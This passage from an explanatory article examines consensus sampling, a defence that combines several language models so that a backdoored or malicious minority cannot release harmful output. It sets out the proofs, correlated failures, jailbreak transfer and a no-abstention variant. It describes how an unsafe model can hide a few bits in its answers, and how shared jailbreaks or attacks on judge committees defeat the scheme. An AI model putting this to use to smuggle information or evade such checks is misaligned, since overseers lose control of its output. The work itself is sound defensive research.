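where the safest models are those with the smallest p_i(U). To prove it, note that the average of the s smallest probabilities of y is at most the average over any fixed group of s models, including the s safest. Adding this up over all answers in U bounds the risk in one round, and R rounds multiply it by at most R. If two of three models write burglary instructions with probability one in a million, and R is 10, the system does so with probability at most one in 100,000, whatever the third model does.

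Kalai and colleagues show that the algorithm is equivalent to drawing R answers from the safe models and letting an attacker who controls the other models choose one of them or abstain. The attacker can pick the worst of the R answers but can't add a new one. Because there are R + 1 options, an unsafe model can hide at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information in a response, or 3 bits for R = 7. As with VALID, the risk accumulates over repeated queries.

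The proof uses only the probabilities of the answers, so the theorem holds for every prompt and every set U. Nobody has to list the harmful answers or train a judge to recognise them, and people who disagree about what is harmful can each apply it to their own U.

But U can also be a set of unusually good answers. Suppose one model solves a hard problem 90% of the time, and the other two each solve it once in 10,000 attempts. With R = 10, the system releases a solution at most once in 1,000 attempts. Kalai and colleagues consider this loss unavoidable, because a model that is far better than the others could also be the malicious one.

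### The abstention theorem

A second theorem limits how often the system abstains, and the limit depends on the models' overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the smallest probability that any model in the group gives that answer. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if every answer has zero probability under at least one of them.

The theorem requires a safe majority, s > k/2. Take any group of s models, and let Δ be the largest overlap among any k − s + 1 models within it. Then

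Pr[the system abstains] ≤ (1 − Δ/s)^R.

Only k − s models can be outside the s that give y the lowest probabilities, so a subgroup of k − s + 1 models must include at least one of those s. The average of the s smallest probabilities is therefore at least 1/s times the smallest probability in the subgroup. Summing over all answers shows that each round releases an answer with probability at least Δ/s.

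With k = 3, s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2 between the safe models, each round succeeds with probability at least 0.1. Guaranteeing an abstention rate below 1% takes 44 rounds, since 0.9^44 is about 0.0097. The safety theorem then limits the risk to 44 times the safe models' average, but this bound is loose. If each of R rounds releases something with probability Z, the exact multiplier is (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z, which is never more than 1/Z, or at most 10 in this example. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule can abstain less than the algorithm without a higher worst-case multiplier, or achieve a lower multiplier without abstaining more.

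They tested the algorithm on an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources produced ordinary images, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in each image. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never released an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. Because the two ordinary sources were the same model, their overlap was perfect, and the theorem limits abstention to 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25% for one to four rounds. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works, but does not show that separately trained models overlap enough.

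### When two models share a fault

Suppose the crime-novel prompt leads two of the three models to write the same burglary instructions, so the probabilities are 0, 0.3 and 0.3. The two smallest average 0.15 and all three average 0.2, so the algorithm releases the instructions three times out of four when a model proposes them. The theorem still holds, but its limit is now 0.15R, which exceeds 1 from the seventh round on. The limit is this high because only one model was safe on this prompt, and the developers had assumed that two were.

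Setting s = 1 would block these instructions, because at least one model gives them a probability of 0. The safety theorem would then need only one safe model, but any single model could make the system abstain on every prompt by giving the other models' answers a probability of 0. If the prompt works on all three models, no choice of s helps.

The algorithm sometimes does better than the theorem suggests. If the two compromised models write different instructions, each text has probability 0.3 under one model and 0 under the other two, so the algorithm releases neither. This could happen often, because long answers rarely match word for word. For the same reason, the system would also abstain on harmless long answers.

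### The assumptions under a semantic attack

In these theorems, "safe" describes how a model behaves on one particular prompt. Unlike VALID's guide, every model in the group receives the prompt, so an attacker who finds a prompt that makes the safe models riskier also raises the limit. The method is therefore better suited to backdoors than to jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone has planted in one model, and it normally has no effect on the others, while a jailbreak such as a persuasive story may work on all of them.

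The safe models' answers must also overlap. Suppose one model writes "large" 90% of the time and "big" 10% of the time, and another does the reverse. Their overlap is 0.2 on a sentence with one such choice, but only about 0.0018 on a text with nine independent choices. At that overlap, a system with a hostile third model would still abstain 41% of the time after 1,000 rounds. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model may stick to the convention it started with. If each model chose one word at the start and kept to it, the overlap would stay at 0.2 however long the text was. However, Vyas and colleagues found very little overlap even between models trained by the same method.

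Overlap is much easier to get with short answers. If two models label a prompt "allow" with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, their overlap is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, so consensus sampling may suit a filter better than a chatbot. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest giving one model several sets of instructions, or having large models supply hints to a small model that writes the final text. Both methods increase overlap, but a prompt that works on the shared model may work on every version of it, so that they all agree on a bad answer.

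The algorithm needs the probability each model assigns to text that other models wrote. Developers can compute this for models they run themselves, but many commercial services return only text. The proof also assumes that the reported probabilities are genuine. Kalai and colleagues recommend checking that each model's probabilities for the next token add up to 1.

### Models that fail together

The safety theorem does not assume that models fail independently, but developers often do when they estimate how many will be safe. Suppose each of three models fails on 10% of jailbreaks. If the failures are independent, at least two models fail on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, of them. If the models all fail on the same jailbreaks, the figure is 10%, and the group is no safer than one model. Maloyan also assumes independence to prove a general result about voting, that a committee's accuracy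 approaches 100% as it adds members if each is right more than half the time.

Tests on exam questions show that models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. Accurate models may therefore be worse at catching each other's mistakes.

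Comparing models in pairs can also hide failures shared by the whole group. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter. All three might be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems and found that all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The result rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

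Shared errors also limit the benefit of voting on code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible gain. Knight and Leveson had found earlier that programs written by separate human teams also tend to fail on the same inputs.

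Choosing models from different companies may not prevent shared failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that company names are weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a more direct test. They measure how much less space two models' answers take when compressed together rather than separately, after correcting for how often each character appears. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing models this way could reduce shared errors, but even the least similar pairs shared many.

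These studies measure mistakes that models make when no one is attacking them. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer between models that process ordinary prompts in similar ways. Jailbreaks that assign the model a persona transferred far more often than those written in a cipher. This is a particular problem for consensus sampling, because the same fluent attack is probably more likely to work on models that are similar enough to produce overlapping answers.

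Maloyan reports that committees of different models make judges more robust to prompt injection, and that the models' errors were weakly enough correlated for voting to work. A developer would have to measure that correlation for the models and attacks in question, and an attacker would look for prompts on which most of the committee fails.

### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Reliable Consensus Sampling, a variant from December 2025, never abstains (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*). It runs the same R rounds but keeps every rejected answer. If no round releases an answer, a "trace phase" takes up to s of the rejected answers with the highest acceptance ratios and returns the one whose k − s largest probabilities have the highest sum.

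In exchange, the safety guarantee now needs a safe majority, which the original needs only to limit abstention. The bound also has an extra term:

risk ≤ R · μ + (1 − Z)^R · ρ,

where μ is the average risk of the safe models, Z is the probability that a round releases an answer, and ρ is the probability that the trace phase returns a harmful one. Cui and colleagues treat the extra term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. But their final bound, k times the average risk of the safe models, also requires R to be no larger than k. With Z = 0.1, reducing (1 − Z)^R below 1% takes 44 rounds, and therefore at least 44 models.

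With few models and rounds, the extra term can be large. Suppose two of three models are identical and safe, and spread their probability over many harmless answers. The third always writes the same harmful answer, which the others never write. With s = 2 and R = 2, consensus sampling abstains a quarter of the time and never releases the harmful answer. In the trace phase, both rejected answers are candidates, and the variant picks the harmful one whenever it is among them, because its largest probability under any model is 1. The variant returns the harmful answer 22% of the time. If the safe models had almost no overlap, it would return that answer about 56% of the time, more often than picking a model at random would.

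The experiments in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* used probability distributions based on three Qwen models' outputs on harmful requests, and simulated unsafe models by altering those distributions. The table gives average results as percentages, with the share from unsafe models calculated as the remainder.

| Unsafe models | Method | From safe models | From unsafe models | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
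| A minority | Original | 20.39 | 7.82 | 71.79 |
| A minority | Variant | 82.88 | 17.12 | 0 |
| Half | Original | 15.83 | 11.65 | 72.52 |
| Half | Variant | 81.49 | 18.51 | 0 |
| Colluding | Original | 1.45 | 15.60 | 82.95 |
| Colluding | Variant | 67.90 | 32.10 | 0 |

Cui and colleagues emphasise the large rise in answers from safe models, which matters to users who need an answer. But the share of answers from unsafe models also rose in every setting, and about doubled in two. The original method may be better for applications where a harmful answer is much worse than none.

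The experiments also count answers by which model wrote them, without judging whether any were harmful. The original method releases an unsafe model's answer only if enough other models give it some probability, so many of those answers could be harmless. The trace phase has no such requirement. A safe model's answer may also be harmful if the prompt successfully jailbreaks the model.

Cui and colleagues add a feedback step for use after release. When someone finds that an answer was unsafe, the system stops using the model that gave that answer the highest probability for similar prompts. In their simulations, about 90% of the models identified this way were unsafe. This step needs someone to recognise harm, a requirement that consensus sampling was designed to avoid.

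One proposal for services that hide probabilities is to ask each model to score every candidate answer instead. But the safety proof requires a safe model's probabilities for harmful answers to add up to a small number. Scores don't have to meet this requirement, so the proof doesn't apply to them.
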